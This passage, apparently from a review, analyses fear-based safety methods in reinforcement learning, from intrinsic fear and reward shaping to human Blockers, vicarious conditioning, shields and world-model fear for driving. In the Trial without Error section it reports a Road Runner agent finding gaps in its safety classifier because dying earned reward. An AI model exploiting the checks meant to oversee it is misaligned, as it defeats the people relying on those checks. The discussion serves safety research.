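Ferguson and Law (2018), in *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning*, found something similar with a simulated car. The car had to reach a target while avoiding the boundaries and another moving vehicle. It received a reward of -1 for a collision and +1 for reaching the target. They trained it with PPO, but it still crashed occasionally after hundreds of millions of steps, which they attributed to forgetting. They then saved the starting position of every run that ended with a negative reward, and started some later runs from those positions. The car drove more cautiously and its value estimates changed visibly, but its average reward did not improve.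 Crashes may still have become rarer if the car also reached the target less often.

Their simulation also included penalty regions near the boundaries, which resemble a fear radius. To discourage the car from approaching the boundaries, it received a penalty of 0.01 for each step inside one of these regions. When they transferred the policy to a real one-twelfth-scale car, it did not hit a boundary in hours of testing. It did collide with the other vehicle, which existed only in simulation, and Ferguson and Law attribute most of the drop in its reward to those collisions. This difference only suggests that the penalty regions helped, since a fixed boundary is easier to avoid than a moving vehicle.

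Xu and colleagues give a more favourable account of memory. They divided their replay buffer into safe and unsafe parts to counter forgetting. Their baseline with an undivided buffer kept having catastrophes even after its performance had levelled off, while their adapted version of the method from *Trial without Error*, which used the divided buffer, had far fewer. They credit the divided buffer, but that version also blocked dangerous actions and penalised the agent for attempting them, so how much the buffer contributed is unknown.

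Memory alone works best when the agent meets exactly the same situation again. Shperberg and colleagues stored every catastrophic state-action pair in a table and barred the agent from repeating them. This table, called a shield, needs no fear factor and keeps every entry. Several agents can share it, so each can avoid the others' mistakes. In a small test environment, PPO with the shield had fewer catastrophes and earned more reward than ordinary PPO and a range of safety methods. The advantage was greatest when several agents shared their experience or faced a series of tasks with the same dangers.

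Shperberg and colleagues acknowledge that the shield depends on strong assumptions. Something must tell the agent which action was fatal, the list must fit in memory, and the states must be discrete. In Adventure Seeker, the player almost never stands at exactly the same position on the hill twice, so a table of past falls would rarely apply. A trained network could recognise similar positions, as the fear model does, but it might also forbid safe actions or let the agent repeat an old mistake. The researchers suggest combining the two, with a table for mistakes the agent has made and a network for similar ones.

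## What a fear penalty guarantees and how it goes wrong

Subtracting fear from the reward changes the agent's objective, so the policy that maximizes reward minus fear may earn less actual reward than the best available policy. Lipton and colleagues proved an upper limit on that loss. The limit is small if a good policy rarely goes near danger and the fear factor is modest.

### A limit on the lost reward

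The theorem scores a policy by its average reward per step, with later steps discounted. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, so does the average. Let π* be an optimal policy for the original reward, and suppose it is in the danger zone at most a fraction ε of the time. Let π_F be the best policy for reward minus fear. Write R for a policy's average reward and R_F for the average after the fear penalty. The theorem is

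R(π*) − λε ≤ R(π_F) ≤ R(π*)

The right-hand side holds because no policy earns more than π*. The left-hand side takes three steps.

1. Charge π* for fear. An accurate fear model outputs at most 1 inside the danger zone and 0 outside it, so π* pays at most λ on a fraction ε of its steps. Therefore R_F(π*) ≥ R(π*) − λε.
2. Once fear counts, no policy beats π_F. Therefore R_F(π_F) ≥ R_F(π*).
3. Fear only subtracts. Therefore R(π_F) ≥ R_F(π_F), which is at least R(π*) − λε.

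If λ is 0.5, as in the Atari experiments, and ε is 0.02, the fear penalty lowers the agent's reward by at most 0.01 per step. If λ is 40, as in Adventure Seeker, the same ε allows a loss of up to 0.8 per step, almost the whole reward range. If some optimal policy never enters the danger zone, ε is 0 and the penalty causes no loss, however large λ is.

A λ of 40 is fairly harmless in Adventure Seeker. The three steps work for any policy, not just the optimal π*. A player who turns back at 0.9 goes above 0.95 on roughly 150 steps in a million, so λε is about 40 × 0.00015, or 0.006. The best fearful policy must therefore earn at most about 0.006 less than that player's average of 0.9.

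Freeway fits the theorem less well. A chicken on a busy road is often within five steps of a collision, so even a good policy spends much of its time in danger. The rewards are also sparse. If a crossing takes 100 decisions and earns one point, the best policy averages 0.01 per step, so a guarantee of losing at most 0.01 per step would hold even if the chicken never left the kerb. The chicken did learn to cross in the experiment, but the theorem does not imply that it would.

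By the same argument, the best fearful policy, π_F, is never more exposed to danger than π*. If π_F had a higher average fear, π* would beat it on reward minus fear, because π* has at least as much reward. But π_F maximizes reward minus fear by definition. Both guarantees concern ideal policies, and neither shows that a DQN will find such a policy or keep it.

A designer can also set a limit on average fear and let λ adjust to it. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* does this by treating λ as a dual variable, which rises while average fear is above the limit and falls while it is below. The designer still has to choose the limit, but "average fear below 0.02" is easier to interpret than "λ equals 40".

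### When the fear model makes mistakes

A trained fear model will give some states the wrong score. Lipton and colleagues proved a second theorem about the cost of these errors. Suppose the model learns from N examples, and let V be its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that models of its type can label in every possible way. More flexible models have a larger V. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss in reward minus true fear is at most a constant times

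λ · (V + log(1/δ)) / N

A wrong score changes the penalty at a state by at most the fear factor λ, so the loss depends on how often the agent visits wrongly scored states. A standard result in learning theory limits that frequency. The resulting bound on the loss is proportional to λ and inversely proportional to the number of examples.

The formula is more useful for these proportions than for actual numbers, because the constant in the proof is 3,200. Even when V is only 100, bringing the bound on the classification error down to 1% takes about 32 million examples.

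The full theorem also covers an agent that plans with a smaller discount factor than the true one. Errors about distant states then matter less, but the agent also neglects distant rewards. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 cuts the error term to a fifth but adds a new term of 0.8, so the change is rarely worthwhile.

The bigger difficulty is that the learning-theory result assumes independent examples drawn from the states the agent will visit when it acts on the fear model. The algorithm instead takes half its examples from each buffer. Many of them were collected under older policies, and neighbouring states from one run are nearly identical. The 1/N rate also requires that some model of the chosen type could label every state correctly. No model can do this on Cart-Pole, because the same state may be in both buffers.

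In an appendix, Lipton and colleagues allow for a policy that changes as the fear model learns. Their bound then gains a term proportional to λ and to how much the mix of visited states shifts between updates. They expect the shifts to shrink as learning settles. A large λ increases this term directly and can also cause the shift by driving the agent abruptly out of a region.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

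Potential-based shaping needs no assumption about how often a good policy meets danger. Its added reward, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), never changes which policies are optimal. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, sets out the proof for Q-values. The correct values satisfy

Q(s, a) = average of [r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

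Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = average of [r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ·max(Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the same equation for the shaped reward, with Q − Φ in place of Q. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, subtracting it doesn't change how the actions rank.

Shaping that is not potential-based can go badly wrong. Klassen describes a 1998 experiment in which a simulated bicycle got a reward for riding towards its goal and no penalty for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that any shaping reward that is not potential-based can lead to a worse policy unless one knows more about the problem. Intrinsic fear is not potential-based, and the extra knowledge it relies on is an assumption that good policies avoid the danger zone.

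A designer could give fear the required form by setting Φ(s) = −λF(s). In the earlier car example, the near state has a fear score of 0.8, λ is 10, γ is 0.9, and Φ is 0 once the run ends.

| Step | Intrinsic fear | Potential-based fear |
|---|---|---|
| Far to near | −8 | −7.2 |
| Near to crash | −10 | +8 |
| Discounted total | −17 | 0 |

The potential-based version adds the fear penalty back at the moment of the crash. Without this the total would not cancel, though it looks absurd. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) presents a general method for converting intrinsic rewards into a form that preserves the optimal policies. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains that the method in effect subtracts all the accumulated intrinsic reward at the last step of a run. Because a fear penalty is a negative reward, subtracting it adds the full penalty back,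 whether or not the run ended in a crash.

Potential-based fear cannot make the best policy more cautious than the original reward already makes it. This is fine in Adventure Seeker, where a fall ends all future reward, but potential-based fear doesn't help if the designer left the harm from a crash out of the reward.

Potential-based fear might not solve the forgetting problem either. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a table-based Q-learner with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as one that starts with Φ added to its estimates. In a table, potential-based fear therefore only sets the initial estimates, which experience gradually replaces. A neural network might retain more of its effect, because the fear model is separate from the Q-network and its output enters every update. Lipton and colleagues did not test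 a potential-based version.

### Half-and-half training exaggerates risk

Because half of the fear model's training examples are danger states, its scores treat danger as far more common than it is.

Suppose 1% of the states an agent meets are danger states, so the odds of danger are 1 to 99 before anyone looks at the state itself. Looking at it multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often such a state turns up among danger states than among safe ones:

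true odds = likelihood ratio × 1/99

In half-and-half training the starting odds are 1 to 1:

trained odds = likelihood ratio = 99 × true odds

A state of exactly average risk has a 1% chance of danger, or true odds of 1/99. Its trained odds are 1, so the fear model scores it 0.5.

| True chance of danger | Fear score | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 90 times |
| 1% | 0.50 | 50 times |
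| 10% | 0.92 | 9 times |
| 50% | 0.99 | 2 times |

A smaller λ doesn't correct this, because the exaggeration is uneven. A state with a 50% chance of danger should get 50 times the penalty of a state with a 1% chance, but here it gets twice the penalty.

If the model can separate safe states from dangerous ones, the effect is mild. The middle of the hill in Adventure Seeker has a risk far below average and would still get a score near zero. The problem is states the model cannot separate. A model that has learned nothing gives every state a score of 0.5, which with a λ of 40 means a penalty of 20 per step, more than any reward in the game could offset.

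Exaggerated scores also weaken the first theorem. Its proof uses only the average fear score along the route of π*, which ε can replace when the model is accurate. If exaggerated scores raise that average to 0.05, a λ of 40 allows a loss of 2, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

Medical statisticians have measured the same distortion. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) trained simple classifiers on simulated patients, 1% of whom had the condition. After balanced training, the log odds were typically too high by 4.5 or more. The calculation above gives an error of ln 99, or about 4.6. Balancing did not help the classifiers rank patients by risk, and adjusting a single constant afterwards removed almost all the error. The review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) describes similar results from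 1,566 prediction models built on real health databases.

Dividing the trained odds by 99 reverses the distortion. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) gives the equivalent formula for probabilities, which turns a score of 0.5 back into 1%. This correction is exact only if balancing changed only the proportions of the two classes. Liu also found that balancing can harm calibration by leaving too little training data. On a dataset with 70 common cases for every rare one, discarding common cases until the classes were equal raised the average calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. A control experiment showed that most of this increase came from training on the roughly 50 cases that remained. A fear model that has seen only a few crashes also has few distinct examples of danger to learn from.

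The correction would have to keep changing as the agent learns. If danger states fall from 1% to 0.01% of its experience, the correction factor rises from 99 to 9,999. The agent's new policy also changes what its safe and dangerous states look like, so someone would have to check the scores against fresh outcomes.

Correcting the scores might not make the agent safer, though. At a 1% base rate, the scores of 0.1 to 0.5 that seemed to help on Cart-Pole correspond to true risks of about 0.1% to 1%. With scores that low, the early warning might have disappeared unless the designer raised λ.

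### False alarms that preserve themselves

If the fear model misses a dangerous state, the agent eventually enters it and crashes, and the crash supplies the missing examples. If the model rates a harmless state as dangerous, the agent avoids it and so collects no evidence that it is harmless, and the state's fear score stays high.

Suppose a robot can use a corridor that earns 0.9 per step or a detour that earns 0.6. Both are safe, but the fear model wrongly gives the corridor a score of 1. With λ at 0.5, the corridor is worth 0.4 after the penalty, so the robot takes the detour. All its new examples come from the detour, where the fear model is right. The model's measured error is therefore zero, but the robot earns 0.3 less per step than it would in the corridor, however many examples it collects.

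This case exposes a gap in the second theorem. The proof requires the fear model's errors to be small along both the best policy's route and the fearful agent's. Examples from the fearful agent's route cannot ensure small errors along the best policy's route, so the loss may not shrink as N grows.

Random exploration helps only a little. An agent with two actions that acts at random 10% of the time makes a given unwanted move with probability 0.05 at each step, so it makes four in a row about six times in a million. Whether a safe visit helps correct the score depends on the version of the algorithm. In the step-by-step listing by Lipton and colleagues, each step without a catastrophe adds the run's earlier states, except the most recent few, to the safe buffer, so a safe trip through the corridor counts as evidence. Their written description adds safe states only when a run ends in a catastrophe,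 so an agent that has stopped crashing could pass through the feared corridor a thousand times without changing the corridor's score.

People also avoid things long after the danger has gone. In *Costly avoidance of Pavlovian fear stimuli and the temporal dynamics*, participants were still giving up rewards to avoid a feared cue after 324 trials without harm.

In *The Irrational Machine*, Howard (2025) calls persistent avoidance in a machine a phobia and produces examples in a simulation. An agent looks for food on a 10 by 10 grid with obstacles. It can see all the food but can't tell which items are poisonous. Eating a poisonous item leaves a trail of bad memories on the agent's map, and the agent penalizes the marked squares when it plans its next route.

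In one printed example, the agent took 12 moves to reach food that was 10 moves away. Bad memories made up 40% of the planned cost of the route it chose. In another, it walked five moves to one food item when another was four moves away. In both cases, the agent chose the longer route decisively because its memories made the shorter one look worse.

These are small detours, and two hand-picked traces don't show how often they occur or how long they last. Howard's agent uses a map of remembered costs, with no fear network or replay buffer. The simulation does show that avoidance can arise when the agent sees the whole map and plans competently. Howard argues that such an agent needs to deliberately retest options it has given up. For the related problem of an agent that won't enter unknown territory, he suggests a bonus for exploring and a lower penalty wherever the measured risk stays low.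 He does not test either remedy.

### A fear bias that adapts to uncertainty

Re-testing avoided places is risky because some of them really are dangerous. In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose making fear strong while the world is unpredictable and weaker as the agent comes to understand it.

Their agent has two learning systems. The instrumental system is ordinary Q-learning, with rewards and punishments combined. The Pavlovian system, named after the conditioning experiments, learns only how much pain to expect in each state. Its estimate, P(s), makes withdrawal more likely but leaves the Q-learning target alone. The agent scores each action as

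(1 − ω)·Q(s, a) + ω·P(s) if a is a withdrawal action

(1 − ω)·Q(s, a) otherwise

and tends to choose actions with higher scores. The weight ω runs from 0 to 1 and sets how strongly fear influences the choice. A designer can change it at any moment, whereas a DQN would have to relearn its values after a change in λ.

In the adaptive version, the agent keeps a running average Ω of the size of its prediction errors and sets ω = min(κΩ, 1), where κ is a scaling constant, so large errors make it more cautious.

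Mahajan and colleagues tested this in a grid with a goal worth 1 and painful squares that each carried a penalty of 0.1. They ran each agent for 1,000 episodes and averaged the results over ten repetitions. With ω fixed at 0.5, the agent suffered less pain than an ordinary Q-learner but took more steps to reach the goal. At 0.9 it did badly on both measures, because it avoided pain so strongly that it neglected the goal. The adaptive agent was almost as safe as the one fixed at 0.5 and much faster. Its ω settled at 0.42 instead of falling to zero because 10% of moves went in an unintended direction, so some surprise always remained.

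Another of their tests shows how constant fear can keep an agent from learning the value of a reward. In a T-shaped maze, the left arm led to a reward of 0.1 and the right arm to a reward of 1, behind a painful patch that subtracted at least 0.5 in total. After discounting, the right arm was slightly better. The ordinary Q-learner reached both goals about equally often. With a stronger constant bias, the agent visited the right arm less, so the reward's value did not spread back through its estimates. The pain in this maze was real, but the missing data had the same effect as it would after a false alarm.

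They also looked for an adaptive bias in people. In virtual reality, 28 volunteers saw jellyfish of four colours and had to either touch each one or pull their hand back. The wrong choice usually brought an electric shock. For two of the colours, the choice mattered only in the second half of the 240 trials. Simple measures of choices and reaction times showed no significant effect. A model with an adaptive ω fit the data better than one with a fixed ω, but the largest improvement came from adding a general tendency to touch or withdraw. Uncertainty only decreased during the task, so the experiment could not show whether people's fear bias rises again when the world becomes less predictable.

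*Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) applies a related combination to navigating agents. Cues that predict danger trigger immediate avoidance while the agents are still learning to plan. Agents in more confined areas relied on those cues for longer.

The adaptive bias is a promising but incomplete answer to the problem of false alarms. Mahajan and colleagues tuned its settings separately for each grid, and claim only that good settings exist. They also trained the withdrawal actions beforehand in the same grid, using only punishments, so the agent started out knowing which way to retreat. They acknowledge that an ordinary learner more sensitive to punishment might behave similarly.

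Whether fear fades also depends on how the agent averages surprise. If it keeps a separate average for each state, its fear of a state it avoids never declines, because it records no new prediction errors there. If it keeps one average for the whole environment, fear declines everywhere once the places it visits become predictable. The agent can then return to a harmless corridor and learn that it is safe, but its fear of real hazards has weakened too.

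That risk was tolerable in these simulations because the agents stored their Q-values in tables, which preserved the effect of past pain. A DQN lacks this protection. During a long stretch of safe driving, its prediction errors would be small, so ω would be low just when the network is most likely to have lost what it learned about the wall.

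## Learning danger from examples and from other people

Intrinsic fear requires the agent to experience catastrophes, because Lipton and colleagues train the fear model on the agent's own crashes. In Adventure Seeker this means a few falls, but nobody would accept even one crash from a robot that works near people. The alternative is to give the agent some knowledge of danger before it starts, and the obvious source is a person who already has it.

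### A human who blocks the action

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested the most direct version of this idea on Atari games. A person watches the agent play a slowed-down game and sees each action before it takes effect. If the action looks catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty in place of its reward. After about four and a half hours, a neural network called the Blocker, which has learned to imitate the person's decisions, takes over for the rest of the agent's training.

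The Blocker stays fixed while the agent learns, so it does not forget dangers during long periods of safe behavior. Its labels come from people who foresee the danger, so the agent does not have to crash first. It also stops the dangerous action, whereas a fear penalty only makes that action less attractive.

Atari games involve no real harm, so the researchers chose events to count as catastrophes, such as moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong or shooting the player's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders. Without oversight, agents had more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. When a human and then a Blocker oversaw them, they had none and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker even kept out an agent that had previously learned to seek the forbidden zone.

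Without the Blocker, the penalty did not end the catastrophes in Pong, even though it exceeded the best score any agent achieved. After an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action still drifted between one in a billion and three in ten. The same comparison in Space Invaders is less informative because the learning algorithm there capped every penalty at 1.

The method worked less well in the third game, Road Runner. The catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, but an agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of that level and scores more points than it would on the next. The first Blocker worked for 16 million frames. The agent then learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner, a position the Blocker did not classify as dangerous, and deaths rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting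 labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. An agent that gains reward from a catastrophe will find gaps in a classifier by trial and error, and it would find gaps in a fear model the same way.

Saunders and colleagues also calculated how much human time their method needs:

time = seconds per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of danger took about four and a half hours of human oversight, at 0.8 seconds per observation and 166 observations per example. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it tried to enter only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples from this agent would take 110 days. Safe behavior therefore makes examples of danger scarce for a human overseer, as it does in a replay buffer.

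### A few examples instead of hours of watching

A person can save most of that time by choosing the examples in advance. In *Fear based Intrinsic Reward as a Barrier Function for Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Sanchez, Sahin and Heard trained a memory network on images from an empty room in a simple grid world, with some images marked as situations to avoid. The agent then lost reward in proportion to how closely its current view resembled the marked images.

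The researchers placed agents in four other grid tasks with lava or moving obstacles, and the fear transferred unpredictably. In the moving-obstacle task, networks that classified the training images with 68% to 95% accuracy produced avoidance, but one with 100% accuracy failed. In one lava task, a network with 100% accuracy worked. In another, a network with 72% accuracy worked, but one with 80% accuracy failed. The researchers suspect that the most accurate networks had learned details specific to the empty room. That is plausible, but the pattern rests on individual training sessions. A designer could not have predicted from the accuracy which fears would transfer.

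A single image also cannot show whether the agent is walking towards a hazard or past it, so in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez and colleagues gave the network short sequences of images. They tested it in Sidewalk, a three-dimensional game in which the agent has up to 150 steps to reach a goal along a pavement. Stepping into the road ends the run without any penalty. In the earlier example of the wall, the car lost its future reward when it crashed. But an agent that has never reached the goal in Sidewalk expects no reward whether it lives or dies, so ordinary learning does not teach it to stay out of the road.

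The researchers recorded 38 danger examples, in each of which the agent started somewhere safe and headed for the road within three actions. Another 38 examples showed three actions in other directions. The memory network turns each sequence into a vector, a list of numbers, and stores it. During the task it encodes the agent's last three views in the same way and compares the result with the stored vectors. It then outputs a probability p that the agent is repeating a danger sequence. The fear penalty is

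v·p if p is above a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise

where v sets the size of the full penalty. The agent learned with PPO from the task reward minus this penalty. A comparison agent used single-image fear, which had no threshold and so charged something at every step.

In *Intrinsic Vicarious Conditioning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues repeated the test with 26 danger examples. The 2025 figures below are averages over 1,000 runs in each of five training sessions, and the 2026 figures cover the last 200 runs of each session.

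| Fear signal | Steps per run, 2025 | Fear penalty per run, 2025 | Steps per run, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 0 | 117 |
| Single image, always on | 61 | 29.6 | 44 |
| Three images, θ = 0.25 | 129 | 6.2 | 126 |
| Three images, θ = 0.60 | 135 | 3.6 | 142 |
| Three images, θ = 0.95 | 108 | 9.5 | 134 |

A threshold of 0.60 gave the longest runs both times, and in the repeat its lead over the agent without fear was far larger than chance would explain. A few dozen short examples can evidently keep an agent out of the road for longer. Surviving is easy here, though, since an agent that turned on the spot for the whole run would score 150.

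The agents almost never reached the goal. Their average task reward in 2025 was at most 0.001, equivalent to one perfect success in a thousand runs. An earlier method that starts from a ready-made optimal policy scored 0.769. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* describes its agent in the abstract as able to solve environments of this kind. In the 2026 paper, however, Sanchez and colleagues write that the agent "does not solve the environment", which the figures from both tests support.

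### When fear makes survival expensive

Single-image fear roughly halved the agent's survival time because it penalized the agent for every step it stayed alive. The 2025 agents lost 29.6 points over 61 steps, or about 0.49 per step, and the 2026 figures give the same rate. Reaching the goal adds at most 1 point, which offsets two steps of fear. The best policy under this reward is therefore to die as soon as possible, even for an agent that knows where the goal is. If the goal is ten steps away, walking there loses 4.9 points and gains at most 1, a net loss of at least 3.9, while stepping into the road straight away loses about 0.5.

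The threshold removes most of this cost by making safe places free. At θ = 0.60 the agent paid only about 0.03 per step.

Intrinsic fear partly protects against the same trap by applying a penalty of λ to the catastrophe itself, but this may not be enough. If an untrained fear model gives every state a score of 0.5, surviving for two steps brings the same total penalty as crashing, so the agent gains by crashing early unless the task reward makes up the difference. Potential-based fear would avoid this trap.

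A high threshold was unreliable. In the 2026 tests in which agents learned from the fear penalty alone, one or two of the five sessions at θ = 0.95 failed badly, and agents at that setting began training with penalties of 60 to 95 points per run. Sanchez and colleagues attribute this to the strict threshold, but a more likely explanation is that some of the memory networks estimated the probability of danger at above 95% almost everywhere. For any given network, raising the threshold can only remove penalties, and it leaves in place those caused by mistaken estimates above the threshold.

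The same researchers tried a racing game, CarRacing, which they altered so that touching the grass ended the run without a penalty. Agents with a fear based on 26 examples of driving off the road lasted 18 to 25 steps, compared with 33 for agents without fear. The researchers conclude that avoidance is the wrong lesson for a task in which the car must stay on a track and the edge is always near. The continuing penalty for fear probably contributed too. At a threshold of θ = 0.60, the average run earned 1.9 points from the task and lost 5.6 to fear. The total was negative at every threshold they tried, so an agent would have scored better by leaving the track at once.

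Rewarding the agent for resembling good examples had the opposite effect. With 26 examples of driving in the middle of the lane, runs lasted 81 to 88 steps, but the task reward fell from 4.7 to between 1.4 and 2.1. A bonus at nearly every step rewards an agent for staying alive, and these agents survived longer while making less progress round the track.

### The comparison with anxiety

Sanchez and colleagues (2025) compare a low threshold to generalised anxiety disorder. They draw on the theory that people with the disorder store irrelevant features of a threat and so see danger in too many places. An agent penalised for a faint resemblance to danger overgeneralises in a similar sense, but the threshold only controls how readily a match triggers the penalty. The experiment never varied what the network stored, which is what the theory concerns.

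The results do not fit the comparison well either. The researchers expected the agent with the lowest threshold to be the most cautious and have the longest runs, but the agent with the middle threshold lasted longer. They explain that the low-threshold agent found the goal more often, which ends a run early, but the task reward rules this out. As they describe the scoring, a success at step n earns 1 − n/150, so successes that add up to an average reward of 0.001 can shorten the average run by only about 0.15 steps. The actual gap was more than six steps. That gap was also smaller than the spread between training sessions, so it may be due to chance.

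In 2026 Sanchez and colleagues gave the opposite account of the lowest threshold, suggesting that fear fired too rarely to shape behavior. But lowering the threshold cannot make the same network fire less often. The agent with single-image fear was the one that was afraid everywhere, and it learned to walk into the road. The comparison with anxiety illustrates overgeneralising, but these experiments are not evidence about the disorder. The researchers advise against using such fear in critical infrastructure because a badly set threshold could lead to unexpected risk-taking.

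### Borrowing another's fear

In what psychologists call vicarious conditioning, an animal or person learns a fear from another's reaction, without being harmed. Sanchez and colleagues divide this process into four steps and assign each to a part of their system. The system encodes an example (attention), stores it (retention), and recognizes when current behavior resembles it (reproduction). It later tests the learned fear against the task reward, which can confirm or outweigh the fear (reinforcement).

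Each demonstration comes with a number for how good or bad the outcome was, which the agent multiplies by a trust factor between 0 and 1. The experiments set trust to 1 throughout, as if the agent were a young child learning from a parent, and did not test how an agent should treat a less reliable teacher.

The learning in these experiments is "vicarious" only in a loose sense. A child who learns to fear a snake from a parent's face sees the parent from outside and has to connect the expression with the snake. The agent instead receives what the demonstrator saw, already labelled good or bad. This makes the method practical, because it requires neither the demonstrator's actions nor its reward function, but it leaves out the social inference.

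The stored fear also never undergoes extinction, so the penalty remains even if the examples are misleading or the danger disappears. The agent can overcome the penalty only when the task reward is large enough. In Sidewalk, agents almost never earned any task reward, so nothing could have corrected a mistaken fear.

People's physiological responses can provide a danger signal without anyone choosing examples. In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2019) trained an intrinsic reward on pulse measurements that track people's stress responses. Drivers usually become nervous before they lose control, so the signal can come before a collision. This makes it useful for the same reason as a wide fear radius on Cart-Pole, but pulse also responds to things that are not dangerous.

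### The fear field

Knowledge supplied in advance can become wrong when the world changes. This is a particular problem for shields. A shield uses a model of the world to block unsafe actions as the agent works (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*). If the floor becomes slippery, for example, the model's predictions fail and the shield lets dangerous actions through.

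*Fear Field* (Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues, 2023) presents a shield that becomes more cautious when new conditions make its predictions less accurate. The designer lists the unsafe states beforehand, and a small network predicts where each action will lead. After every step, the shield measures the distance δ between the predicted position and the real one. It then forbids the unsafe states and all states within δ of them. This extra margin, the fear field, disappears after the network has learned the new conditions and predicted 800 steps in a row correctly.

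They tested it in Frozen Lake, a 10 by 10 grid with 16 holes. After 350 runs the ice became slippery, and every move carried the robot two squares instead of one. Suppose the robot is two squares from a hole and moves towards it. The outdated model predicts that it will stop one square short, so an ordinary shield allows the move and the robot falls in. If an earlier slip has set δ to 1, the square beside the hole is inside the fear field, and the shield blocks the move. The fear field gives no protection on the first slip, because no prediction has failed yet.

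| Method | Average share of unsafe states |
|---|---|
| Q-learning alone | 0.772% |
| With a shield | 0.0156% |
| With a shield and fear field | 0.00179% |

The ordinary shield produced most of the improvement, cutting the share about fiftyfold. The fear field cut the remainder almost ninefold, and in 60% of the 50 trials the robot never entered an unsafe state. But the fear field also slowed learning after the change, since the margin closed off the familiar route. In two trials the robot also failed to settle on a policy when the ice returned to normal. It kept entering unsafe states and never collected the data it needed to correct its model.

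The fear field ties caution to surprise, as does the adaptive bias that Mahajan and colleagues proposed, but the field forbids actions, whereas the bias only makes withdrawal more likely. The field also depends on a list of known hazards, which seriously restricts its use outside a grid. The group returned to the framework in a longer article, *Towards robust shielded reinforcement learning through adaptive constraints and exploration* (2025). Mondragon Unibertsitatea's 2025 notice of Odriozola-Olalde's doctoral thesis reports safety gains of up to a hundredfold in simulated tasks with changing conditions.

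Other researchers have worked on the same problem without reference to emotion. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a shield that adjusts to hidden changes in how the world behaves. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shield changes continuously as new data arrive. The researchers had to balance safety against exploration, because some of the data that would improve the shield can only be collected by taking actions it blocks.

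## Fear computed by predicting the near future

Fear learned from past catastrophes is triggered by states that resemble those before an earlier crash, so it helps little at a junction unlike any where the agent has crashed. A human driver copes with such a junction by picturing where the other cars will be in a second or two. Several research groups, most of them working on self-driving cars, have given agents a version of this ability using a world model, which predicts what will follow from the current state and a proposed action. The agent runs the model a few steps ahead, and its fear rises if the model predicts a collision or if the prediction is uncertain.

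Such an agent can fear a crash it has never had, but the model still has to learn what leads to a collision, and it learns this mostly from the agent's own driving.

### An adversary that provokes danger

*Fear-Neuro-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presented the best-known version, usually shortened to FNI-RL. Its fear signal combines anticipated harm with uncertainty, according to *'Fearful' self-driving cars are safer on the road* (2024), a summary from the researchers' university, Nanyang Technological University. The car's policy is trained to maximize reward while keeping total fear below a limit.

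A car that learns this well soon stops getting into frightening situations, and a lack of bad experiences is what made the DQN forget. FNI-RL has a second agent, an adversary, whose only goal is to maximise the same fear. *Brain-SAD* (Rong, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a later study that builds on this work, explains that the system combines the two agents' actions at each step. Suppose the car's policy would keep a safe gap behind a lorry and the adversary would accelerate. The combined action closes the gap, and the policy has to learn to recover from a position it would not have reached alone. The project's code page, *FNI-RL* by TMIS-Turbo, calls this adversarial imagination, since the car can meet the danger in the model's simulated future.

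The code page lists five tasks in SUMO, a traffic simulator. Four are turns and crossings at junctions without traffic lights, and the fifth is a long drive through mixed traffic.

He and colleagues found that the car performed about as well as 30 certified human drivers across a range of dangerous scenes. It avoided collisions better than people did when another vehicle suddenly cut into its lane, according to NTU. A computer might be expected to do better there because avoiding the collision depends on fast reactions. The comparison covers only staged emergencies. Crashes are so rare in ordinary traffic that a sample of 30 drivers is too small to show how the car compares with people there.

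### Adding curiosity

Dong Hu and Chao Huang have worked on two systems that pair fear with curiosity. The earlier one, presented in *“Feariosity”-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Efficient Autonomous End-to-End Navigation* (Hu, Mo and colleagues, 2025), is a navigation method for ground robots. It restricts the policy where it detects a hazard but encourages the robot to explore unknown areas. It also scores each stored experience for threat and novelty and adjusts how often training uses that experience. Hu and colleagues report faster learning and higher success rates in simulation and on a real vehicle.

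In all of these methods, the world model is a neural network. If it trains on ordinary samples of the agent's experience, crashes become as rare in its training data as they did in the DQN's, and its collision predictions could gradually become less accurate. The adjusted replay should help by showing the model threatening examples more often, but it would also exaggerate the predicted risk, as half-and-half training does for a fear model.

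*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* presented the later system, SAGE (self-aware guided exploration), in August 2026. SAGE uses fear to decide when the agent should hand control to an expert, which can be a person, a rule-based controller or another trained policy.

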